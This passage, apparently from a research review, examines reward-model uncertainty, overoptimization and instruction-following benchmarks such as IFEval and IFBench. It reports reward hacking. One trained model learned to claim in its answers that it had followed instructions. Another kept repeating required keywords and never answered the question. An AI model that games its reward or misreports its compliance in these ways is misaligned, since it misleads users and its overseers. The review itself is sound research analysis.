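The penalty-only results suggest that the caution penalty contains information about correctness itself, not just about the size of the reward model's error. On BIG-Bench Hard, the answer with the lowest penalty was correct 22.1% of the time at n = 512. At n = 1 all three rules return the same answer, so a random answer's accuracy cannot exceed the reward model's best result of 17.3%, sampling error aside. If the penalty reflected only the likely size of the error, and that size were unrelated to quality, choosing the answer with the lowest penalty would be no better than choosing at random.

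One possible source is typicality. If a language model reaches the right solution more often than any particular wrong one, answers that resemble most of its output will tend to be right. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, relies on the same tendency without a reward model or a predictor. Yu and colleagues do not report a comparison with majority voting.

Format is another source. The GSM8K prompt told the language model to put its final number after four hash signs. Yu and colleagues explain the penalty-only result by saying that on easier problems, most answers contain the right number but some break the format, and the penalty filters those out. Of the six example answers they print in full, the three correct ones include the hash signs and the three wrong ones omit them. One of the wrong answers ranked first out of 1,000 by reward and 996th with the penalty,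 but it had both an arithmetic error and the wrong format, so it is unclear which of them the penalty detected.

The reward model's score of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard also suggests that answer format affected the results. Many of the benchmark's tasks have only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, so guessing would score far higher. The reward model was probably choosing many answers that the grading program could not read, perhaps because they reached the 1,024-token limit before giving a conclusion. A penalty that favours short, complete solutions like those for GSM8K would avoid such answers even if it contained no information about the reward model's errors.

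The penalty can still be useful, since an answer in the wrong format can be a real failure, but the role of formatting affects how far the result should generalise. Regrading the answers with a program that accepts a correct solution in any format would separate the penalty's effect on formatting from its effect on correctness. Another way to separate them would be to check whether, among correctly formatted answers to the same problem, the penalty is higher for those the reward model overrates.

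Open-ended instructions make the distinction more important. If a user asks for a travel post in which every sentence starts with the letter A, a good answer has to be unusual. A predictor trained on ordinary answers may penalise it more than a fluent reply that ignores the request. Training the predictor on answers to many kinds of instruction might reduce the problem, but Yu and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks.

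### Controlling how strongly to select

A developer can limit how strongly the system selects for high reward instead of estimating uncertainty for each answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines overoptimization for methods that choose among sampled answers, and derives conditions under which selecting strongly enough on an imperfect reward must lower true quality. It also proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and then chooses the highest-scoring answer.

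The random number has a mathematical purpose. For a given KL divergence, the highest expected score comes from a distribution that multiplies each answer's ordinary probability by an exponential function of its score. Sampling from it exactly is difficult. Suppose the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the number of samples has a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The probability that no sample scores above s is

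e^(−μ(1 − s)),

so the density of the winning score is proportional to e^(μs), which is exactly the exponential form. The only exception is when the system draws no samples at all, which has a probability of e^(−μ), or 0.7% for μ = 5.

Unlike n, the mean μ can take any positive value, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. A companion procedure, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which true quality peaks. It needs some information about true quality, so developers still need trusted scores, but at an earlier stage. In the experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, such hedging did significantly better than standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

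Yu and colleagues argue that a rule controlling KL divergence adds little to best-of-n, which already limits it. In their GSM8K comparison, caution resisted overoptimization better than three other methods: Best-of-Poisson, a softened version of best-of-n, and the χ² method of Huang and colleagues. Adding caution to any of the three gave about the same stability as caution alone. The comparison favours caution because it covers only GSM8K, and the predictor was trained on GSM8K's training problems.

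Controlling the strength of selection and penalising uncertainty address different failures. A single setting for n or μ cannot distinguish a well-understood answer from a strange one on the same prompt. It can favour a familiar style only by keeping the system's output closer to what the language model ordinarily writes.

### What a gold reward can show about open-ended instructions

A gold reward model can score millions of answers and is good at exposing gross failures. In a reinforcement learning example from Yang and colleagues, the language model was asked to name a company that gives back to its community and ended up repeating variations on "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored the reply at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

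Factual errors are harder to penalise. Coste and colleagues print the answers that their ensembles chose from 12,500 candidates when the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. All three answers name Seattle-Tacoma, but they give its distance as 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles. At most one of these distances can be right, yet Coste and colleagues describe the results of the conservative rules as strong. A gold model without accurate information about the distance can't penalise a wrong one, and proxies trained on its labels can't learn to do so.

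The gold model's own errors matter more as n grows. Proxies learn from its labels, so they can learn its mistakes, and best-of-n then selects answers that both models overrate. The measured gold reward would continue to rise while real quality fell. Eisenstein and colleagues found a sign of this in their reinforcement-learning experiments, where the PaLM-2 judge detected more overoptimization than the evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxies. A gold reward experiment is therefore more likely to miss overoptimization than to show it where there is none, and an improvement is more convincing if an evaluator trained on different data confirms it.

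Checkable answers avoid this problem because a program compares the result with a known solution, so the evaluation doesn't depend on a reward model. They also reveal declines that a gold model might miss, such as the fall to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard. But most open-ended requests have no known solution. For example, people may reasonably disagree about whether an accurate but dull travel post is better than a lively one that is slightly too long.

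Tests such as IFEval lie between the two. Running best-of-n with up to several hundred samples on such prompts would show whether an uncertainty penalty keeps the selected responses following explicit constraints as n increases. The experiment would still need human judgements, or an evaluator independent of the proxy, to assess everything else the user wanted.

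## Effects on instruction following

An uncertainty estimate can help a language model follow instructions only if the reward model, or a stronger judge that receives the uncertain cases, can detect whether an answer follows them. Tests from 2026 suggest that reward models are poor at detecting this.

### How well reward models judge instruction following

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 judges, both general language models and dedicated reward models, on 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. Some instructions are single requests, some continue a conversation, and others involve a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

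For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote all eight answers, which kept differences in style small. Scripts checked the constraints where suitable ones existed, and two people independently checked each of the other answers. An answer counts as better than another only if it follows every constraint that the other follows and at least one more. If one answer follows only the word limit and the other has only the right tone, neither is better. Annotators then removed ambiguous pairs and pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, which left 9,145 preferences.

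Wen and colleagues scored each judge by the Kendall correlation between its ranking of the answers and these preferences. Ignoring ties, this is

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A ranking with eight pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order scores 0.6, and a random ranking scores zero on average. General language models judged the answers both with and without a checklist of the constraints. Reward models that output an overall judgement could not use the checklist.

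| Judge | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | not applicable | 0.133 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | not applicable | 0.040 |

Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average of the dedicated reward models, at 0.133, which means it ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Comparing it with people overstates its weakness, because they had the checklist. Gemini-3-Flash without a checklist is a fairer comparison, and it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2 did as well as Qwen-3-32B, a general model four times its size.

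Reward models can score much higher on other tests than on tests of instruction following. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists results for a version of RM-R1-32B, a reward model that reasons before giving a verdict. The model chose the better answer in 95.3% of RewardBench's chat pairs, but in only 63.2% of pairs built from IFEval, where guessing would get 50%.

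The judges that Wen and colleagues tested did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and fitting a described situation, where they also trailed people by the most. Instructions with sequential tasks or conditional requirements were harder to judge than plain lists of constraints. Judging also became harder with more constraints and with answers from stronger language models.

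The main weakness was in noticing violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its reported violations that are real. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.88 on followed constraints and 0.50 on violated ones. Because the answers followed 74.6% of the constraints, a judge that approved everything would score up to about 0.85 on followed constraints and zero on violated ones.

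### Why flagging errors is not enough

Calibrated confidence alone does not identify which comparisons are wrong. Even an estimate that did would not show whether an answer had missed a required tone or failed to follow the system prompt. The system needs a better source of judgement for the pairs it flags.

Asking the same judge repeatedly improves its judgements only a little. Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over seven judgements from the same model. With the checklist, this raised GLM-4.6's correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 and Qwen-3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.298, and two further votes helped neither model. Many of the errors must therefore recur across samples, and Xue and colleagues' consensus measure would miss them.

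### The Gaussian-process head

Xu and colleagues instead send uncertain pairs to a different and stronger judge. Their preference model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads the prompt and both answers together and produces an embedding h of 4,096 numbers. A fixed random layer then converts h into D = 4,096 features,

φ = √(2/D) × cos(Wh + b),

where W and b contain random numbers that training never changes. A trained list of weights turns the features into a score g, which estimates the reward difference between the answers. This layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions are most certain near its training examples.

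After training, one more pass through the data computes the matrix

H = 0.001 × I + Σ w φφ',

where w = p(1 − p) and p is the predicted preference probability for a training pair. The uncertainty and the final reward difference are

u = √(1 + 10 φ'H⁻¹φ)

reward difference = g / u.

This applies the Bayesian linear head's formula to a pair of answers, which avoids the problem of arbitrary offsets. The cosines also keep the length of φ close to 1, so, unlike in the linear head, an embedding's length alone cannot raise the uncertainty.

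A familiar pair has an uncertainty estimate u close to 1. If the reward difference g is 2, the preference probability is 0.88 at u = 1 and 0.81 at u = 1.4. Dividing by u never changes which answer has the higher reward, so u affects accuracy mainly through routing. Routing doesn't depend on how close the answers are. Two equally good answers to a familiar prompt give g near zero and u near 1, so the pair stays with the preference model.

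The new head was only 0.4 points less accurate than an ordinary head on RewardBench and 0.7 points less accurate on RM-Bench. Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2-Preference, the source of the training data. Within each benchmark, accuracy fell as uncertainty rose, which is necessary for routing to be useful.

### Routing on reward benchmarks

The stronger judge was DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. Xu and colleagues compared sending it the most uncertain pairs with sending it the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent:

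| Benchmark | Pairs sent to judge | No routing | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.3 | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 68.0 | 70.0 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

Random routing measures what the judge contributes without the uncertainty estimate. In the bottom row, uncertainty-based routing raised accuracy by 13.9 points, while random routing would have raised it by 9.1, so choosing uncertain pairs added 4.8 points, about a third of the gain. On RewardBench, where the judge was only five points better than the preference model, choosing uncertain pairs added 2.5 of the 4.3 points gained at the larger budget and 1.7 of the 1.9 gained at the smaller one.

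These differences are unlikely to be noise, at least on RM-Bench. Its 11,943 comparisons come from 1,327 prompts. Even if each prompt counted as a single observation, an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of only about 1.1 points.

Routing uncertain pairs to the judge did not always beat routing random ones. On RewardBench's safety category, accuracy was 90.0% when the judge received the most uncertain 42.5% of all pairs and 91.6% when it received a random 42.5%. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. Even so, routing the most uncertain 9.2% of RewardBench pairs took 245 seconds and reached 89.2% accuracy, while random routing needed 42.5% of the pairs and 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

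Xu and colleagues did not compare their uncertainty estimate with a simpler rule that sends the judge the pairs with the smallest predicted reward differences. Random routing is a weak baseline, since any estimate that ranks errors better than chance should beat it. The results support routing by uncertainty, but they do not show that the Gaussian-process head was necessary.

Xue and colleagues also use more computation on uncertain inputs, but they have the same model reason for longer instead of calling a separate judge. Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 79.2% on RM-Bench. The two systems use different models, so we cannot tell from their scores which routing method is better.

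### Training a language model with routed pairs

Xu and colleagues then used routing to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 19,456 UltraFeedback prompts. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, which form six pairs. Each answer's training signal, called its advantage, is the average of its reward differences from the other three. If the uncertainty for a pair exceeds a threshold, the judge's verdict replaces the preference model's estimate and counts as a difference of 2, 0 or −2.

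A single verdict from the judge can greatly change an answer's advantage. For example, if the preference model scores an answer 0.5 and 0.3 above two of the others and 0.1 below the third, its advantage is 0.7/3 = 0.23. If the judge reverses the third comparison, the advantage rises to 2.8/3 = 0.93.

The Arena-Hard figures below are win rates against an older version of GPT-4, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled.

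| Training | Pairs sent to judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| No routing | 0 | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
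| Random pairs | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from training with the preference model alone, which raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.6 points. Sending about 18% of pairs to the judge added 0.4 points when the pairs were chosen at random, and choosing uncertain pairs instead added another 1.3. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the corresponding gains were 3.09, 0.58 and 0.47 points.

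The training answers were also more familiar to the preference model than the benchmark pairs. At a threshold of 1.30, Xu and colleagues routed 42.5% of RewardBench pairs and 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs, but only 9.0% of training pairs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training on strongly unfamiliar answers, where routing should matter most.

### Whether the differences exceed noise

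The 1.3-point difference on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. Each win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. If the two errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Both models answered the same 500 prompts, so the true standard error may be somewhat smaller.

These intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues report one trained model for each setting. They averaged the AlpacaEval results over three evaluations, which reduces evaluation noise but doesn't measure how much scores would change if the model were retrained. If scores had a standard deviation of one point across training runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point difference would require about ten runs per method.

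The random-routing results suggest that such variation matters. When 6.4% of pairs were routed to the judge at random, the Arena-Hard win rate was 1.6 points lower than with no routing. A generally more accurate judge should not make training worse, unless its verdicts of 2 and −2 were badly matched to the preference model's scale. The largest reported advantage of uncertainty-based over random routing, 2.4 points, also comes from the 6.4% budget, and two thirds of it is due to random routing scoring below no routing.

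The direction of the results is more encouraging than their size. Uncertain routing beat random routing at all three budgets on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. But both benchmarks used the same three pairs of models. If neither method were better, uncertain routing would win all three comparisons on a given benchmark by chance one time in eight. On MT-Bench, uncertain routing won at two budgets and lost at one. The printed MT-Bench averages are also 0.03 to 0.14 higher than the mean of the printed scores for the two turns, a discrepancy as large as some of the differences between methods.

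The accuracy gains on reward benchmarks are therefore well supported, but the gains in trained models are plausible but unproven. They may also be weak evidence of improvement on explicit constraints. DeepSeek-R1 was given six criteria, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, but was not told to check each requirement in the instruction. Without a checklist, DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model from the same company, ordered only about 64% of IF-RewardBench pairs correctly.

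### Earlier results with an uncertainty-aware reward model

In 2024, Lou and colleagues tested their mean-and-variance reward models in best-of-n selection on the original AlpacaEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and GPT-4 compared the selected ones with reference answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. The win rate rose as n increased, but Lou and colleagues show this only as a curve and don't state the margin.

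The result is weak evidence that uncertainty estimates help, because Lou and colleagues describe selecting the best answers with their reward models without an uncertainty penalty in this experiment. The rising curve shows that the rewards were useful for choosing answers, but an ordinary reward model's rewards can be useful for this too.

The training experiments used the reward model's uncertainty. In one, the language model wrote several answers to each of 8,000 prompts per round, the reward model ranked them, and direct preference optimisation trained the language model on the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs could leave the language model worse than it started, but using only the half with lower uncertainty improved it, and worked better than using another reward model that suited the starting model more closely. However, discarding a random half would also have reduced the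 damage from bad pairs. The experiment did not include that comparison, so the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty remains unclear.

In the other experiment, Lou and colleagues used reinforcement learning and penalised answers whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Without the penalty, the trained model beat the starting model 60.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Adding the penalty raised the win rate at thresholds of 10, 30 and 50, and 50 gave the highest. The experiment directly compares training with and without the penalty, but all win rates are against the starting model, and Lou and colleagues chose the best threshold from the results.

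### Variance-aware policy training

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* tests whether uncertainty makes training more dependable, even if it does not raise average quality. The method multiplies the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance σ² of each answer's reward:

objective = average of [reward − σ² × log(π/π₀)],

where π and π₀ are the answer's probabilities under the trained model and the starting model.

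Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability. One has a reward of 2 and a variance of 4, and the other has a reward of 1 and a variance of 1. With an ordinary penalty of weight 1, the best solution gives the higher-reward answer a probability of 73%. With the variance-aware penalty, it gets only 33%. (The closed-form solution in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* omits a constant and would change if every reward rose by the same amount, but the training algorithm does not use it.)

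The experiments paired three small or medium-sized language models with different sources of reward, in seven combinations. For each combination, 80 training runs used the ordinary method and 80 used the variance-aware one. Repeating the runs makes it possible to measure how much results vary between them, which Xu and colleagues' single runs do not show.

For GPT-2, the training reward was the average of ten reward models, and the gold reward came from a larger reward model. The mean gold reward was 0.31 with ordinary training and 0.34 with the variance-aware method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the variance-aware method, the variance between trained models fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that did no better than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. The lower risk would benefit a developer who trains only one model.

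The other six combinations used language models that rated the aesthetic value of a text with an interval on a scale from 1 to 100. Mean scores again hardly differed, and the variance between trained models fell in every case. The share of models that did no better than their starting point also fell in every case, but not always by much:

| Language model | Source of rewards | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
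|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* reports all of these reductions as statistically significant (p < 0.05). With 80 models per method, however, a fall from 48% to 41% has a p-value of about 0.19, and a fall from 29% to 24% about 0.24. Only three of the six reductions in the table, plus the one for GPT-2, are clearly larger than chance would explain.

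The stronger penalty may also explain some of the stability. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the printed algorithm multiplies the ordinary penalty for that answer by 33. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, which usually reduces variation between runs. When the rating scale shrank from 1–100 to 1–10, the method's advantage in variance fell from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* attributes this to smaller differences in uncertainty between answers, but the smaller scale also weakens the whole penalty. A comparison with a constant penalty of the same average strength could separate the two effects.

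The uncertainty estimates in the rating experiments were also unusually reliable. Training drew a random reward from each interval, and evaluation treated the interval's midpoint as the true reward, so the stated variance was correct by construction. Hahami and colleagues warn that a variance term helps only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty, which a real reward model cannot guarantee. None of the seven combinations used an instruction-following benchmark.

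### Constraints that a program can check

Few studies of reward uncertainty test whether the resulting answers meet constraints that code can check. Xu et al. and Lou et al. relied on LLM judges. Pan et al. did not train a language model, but their example of a padded answer is a failure of instruction following because the user had asked for a "brief and practical tip". If the request had set a word limit, a program could have checked whether the answer met it.

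Recent work on such constraints mostly improves how they are checked rather than estimating uncertainty. *VerIF* (2025) trained a language model with rewards from both code and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. The trained model followed every constraint in 84.5% of IFEval prompts. This fell to 76.2% without the code checks and to 74.7% without the language-model judge, even though IFEval is graded only by code. Replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge lowered the score to 76.9%. This 7.6-point drop is much larger than the 1.3-point gain on Arena-Hard from choosing uncertain pairs, although the benchmarks and models differ.

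Liu and Wang divide the work by type of requirement. Their system, ReVeR, writes a list of criteria from the instruction alone, then judges each answer separately. The judge can run a Python program to count words or check a format, and it reads the answer to assess matters such as relevance. The reward is

number of hard rules followed + average quality rating / 101,

where quality ratings range from 0 to 100. An answer that follows three hard rules with an average rating of 20 scores 3.20, and one that follows two with a rating of 95 scores 2.94. Good writing therefore cannot compensate for breaking a rule. With 4 billion parameters, ReVeR was more accurate than rubric-based models with 8 billion parameters on every instruction-following test of reward models.

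Models can also exploit rewards computed by code. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn in *LIFT* that training on simple checkable constraints can push a model away from the main task. They built training data in which the model must write a document from an outline and meet constraints on particular sections. They found much less drift from the main task with this data than with a commonly used training set.

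*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a method closer to an uncertainty penalty. The method sets a likelihood range for each prompt. An answer within the range that earns a reward from the checker also gets a fixed bonus, while an answer above the range gets no reward, even if it meets the constraints. The range limits what the language model can gain from satisfying the checker alone, but it does not estimate how likely a reward is to be wrong.

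A reward model that compares answers more accurately does not guarantee better training. Liu and Wang trained language models against several reward models and found that the one trained against the most accurate pairwise rubric model did worse on IFEval than before training. It had learned to state in its answers that it had followed the instructions.

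## Whether benchmark gains are general gains

IFEval caught that failure because its code checks the constraints and ignores any statement that the answer complied. An LLM judge might have believed the statement. When an uncertainty method raises a benchmark score, better instruction following is only one possible explanation:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Better instruction following | Look for the gain on new kinds of instruction, with several language models and different graders |
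| Longer or better formatted answers | Compare answers of equal length, with the formatting removed |
| A taste that the reward model and judge share | Have people or an unrelated judge grade the same answers |
| Practice on the benchmark's own constraint types | Use constraint types that played no part in training or tuning |
| Chance | Repeat the test with new prompts and new training runs, and report the error |

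Several of these can apply to one result. Few studies of reward uncertainty ran such tests, so most of the evidence comes from work on ordinary reward models.

### Length and formatting

In 2024, AlpacaEval added a length correction based on a regression that models the log-odds of winning. Suppose, ignoring the instruction's difficulty, that a model's log-odds are 0.8, and the regression attributes 0.2 to the model itself and 0.6 to its longer answers. The raw win rate is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

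The correction adjusts only for length, so headings, lists and a confident tone can still raise the score. The correction can also remove part of a real gain if the answers are longer because they cover more of what the user asked for.

A reward model may still choose answers by length after the benchmark is corrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each grade-school maths problem in a set, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then had the same model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length would prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded.

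None of the five reward models judged answers independently of length. An older model from OpenAssistant favoured padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

An uncertainty penalty could offset either bias by accident. If long answers are rare in the preference data, a penalty on unfamiliar answers will favour short ones. That would look like an improvement with the OpenAssistant model and a failure with the newer ones, even if the penalty contained no information about which rewards were wrong.

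Fein and colleagues also tried a direct correction for length. They subtracted the average embedding of the concise answers from that of the padded ones to get a direction that represents length, then removed each new answer's component along it. For a best-of-64 test on 512 AlpacaEval prompts, they computed this direction from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five reward models. On maths problems, a similar correction raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

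A length correction can therefore raise a length-controlled score without an uncertainty estimate. The correction would be a useful baseline for uncertainty penalties because it needs only one reward model and a few hundred prompts.

### Tastes that the reward model and judge share

In one study, reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Removing a single direction from the models' internal representations reduced the bias against hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

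Reward models also respond to the writing style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues measured how typical the answer was of each of ten language models relative to the others, and correlated these measurements with the rewards. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in how the answers rank.

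Training data can give a reward model the same preferences as a benchmark's judge, so selecting for those preferences raises the benchmark score. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, note that UltraFeedback's preferences come from ratings by GPT-4. A reward model trained on them learns to predict GPT-4's preferences, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 is GPT-4 Turbo. Best-of-n with that reward model could raise the win rate even if people saw no improvement.

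Regrading the same answers with a judge from another developer would expose part of this effect. It would miss biases common to most language models, such as a bias toward tidy lists, so a sample of human comparisons is still necessary.

### Practice on familiar constraints

Grading by code removes the influence of a judge's preferences, but a model can still score well because it was trained on the types of constraint that the code checks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to detect this. It has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that do not appear in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt.

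Many models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The lower IFBench scores alone can't establish overfitting, because IFBench's 2:1 ratio of sentence types is harder to satisfy than IFEval's ban on commas, even for a model trained on neither.

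Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained an earlier version of Tulu 3 on prompts that included IFEval's constraint types, once with reinforcement learning using code-checked rewards and once with direct preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning scored 10.0 points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%), but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). With 300 prompts, each IFBench score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the advantage on IFBench's unfamiliar constraints could be zero.

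Even the numbers in a constraint can affect how well training generalizes. In one test, the training prompts set a limit of between 20 and 40 sentences, and the test prompts set a limit of between 1 and 20. Models trained on a separate range like this consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

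More varied practice did carry over to IFBench. The final recipe added 29 new constraint types, none of them in IFBench, and combined several constraints in one prompt. It raised both constraint scores but made the model worse at open-ended requests:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
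| Constraint rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

In one printed example, the prompt asked which price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the question. A model can therefore improve on new constraints without getting better at following the whole instruction.

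The bottom row adds a reward model as a safeguard. An answer that earns a constraint reward gets an extra point if the reward model scores it above 7, and loses half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept less than a quarter of the improvement on IFBench. The threshold of 7 is the same for every prompt, whether or not the reward model can judge the answer reliably. An uncertainty estimate might help, though Pyatkin and colleagues did not try one.

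Scores on IFBench have since risen, but unevenly. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which developed the benchmark, listed GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and the leading Claude models at 54.3% to 58.6%. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broader index of model ability, so general ability and precise instruction following evidently do not always improve together. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. That 0.4-point gap is about one prompt, both in the original benchmark and in the 294-prompt version on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page.

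A developer who picks the weight of an uncertainty penalty because it does well on IFEval has tuned the system to IFEval's constraint types. Filtering can instead remove useful data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, training on the full dataset gave consistently better IFEval results than training on a selected part of it, which suggests that broad coverage matters for instruction following. Lou and colleagues' method keeps only the less uncertain half of the preference pairs, so it might lose some of that coverage.

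### Gains on one preference dataset

A reward model's own improvement may also be limited to one dataset. Le and colleagues studied this in weak-to-strong training, where a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. The smaller model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are.

Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small teacher model on half of the training data with the original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half with preference probabilities, and they trained a larger student model on those labels. One teacher-student pair used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and another used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They tested each student on its source dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

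They report three measures:

- The source gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset.
- The transfer gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the transfer gain minus any accuracy that the student lost, compared with the teacher, on the source dataset.

The net transfer score penalises methods that improve on other datasets but get worse on the one they were trained on. SEAM, an earlier weak-to-strong method, gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3 but lost 15.67 points on HelpSteer3 itself, giving it a net transfer score of −5.72.

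Some gains on the source dataset did not transfer at all. After training on Anthropic Harmless, the Llama student beat its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A variant that encourages confident predictions gained 3.26 points on Anthropic Harmless and lost 0.31 on RAIL.

The results show a less general problem than the paper's title suggests. With the naive method, which trains the student on the teacher's labels, the student gained more on the other dataset than on its source dataset in 17 of the 24 transfers. The gain on the source dataset poorly predicted the gain on the other dataset in both directions.

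The comparison with the teacher also hides how much accuracy the shift costs, because the teacher suffers from it too. These are the accuracies of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, with two larger models for comparison:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, naive training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, anchored training | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
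| Student-sized model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Student-sized model, original labels from the tested dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

On Anthropic Helpful, the naive student is 18.2 points below a model trained on that dataset. 11.7 of those points would remain even with HelpSteer3's original labels, so they come from the change of dataset. The other 6.6 come from the teacher's labels. Across all 24 transfers, the average gap is 6.4 points, and the change of dataset accounts for 5.2 of them.

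Le and colleagues' remedy, anchoring, keeps the student's internal features close to those of the pretrained model. During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model processes the same answers. The loss is

preference loss + λ × average squared difference between the two models' features,

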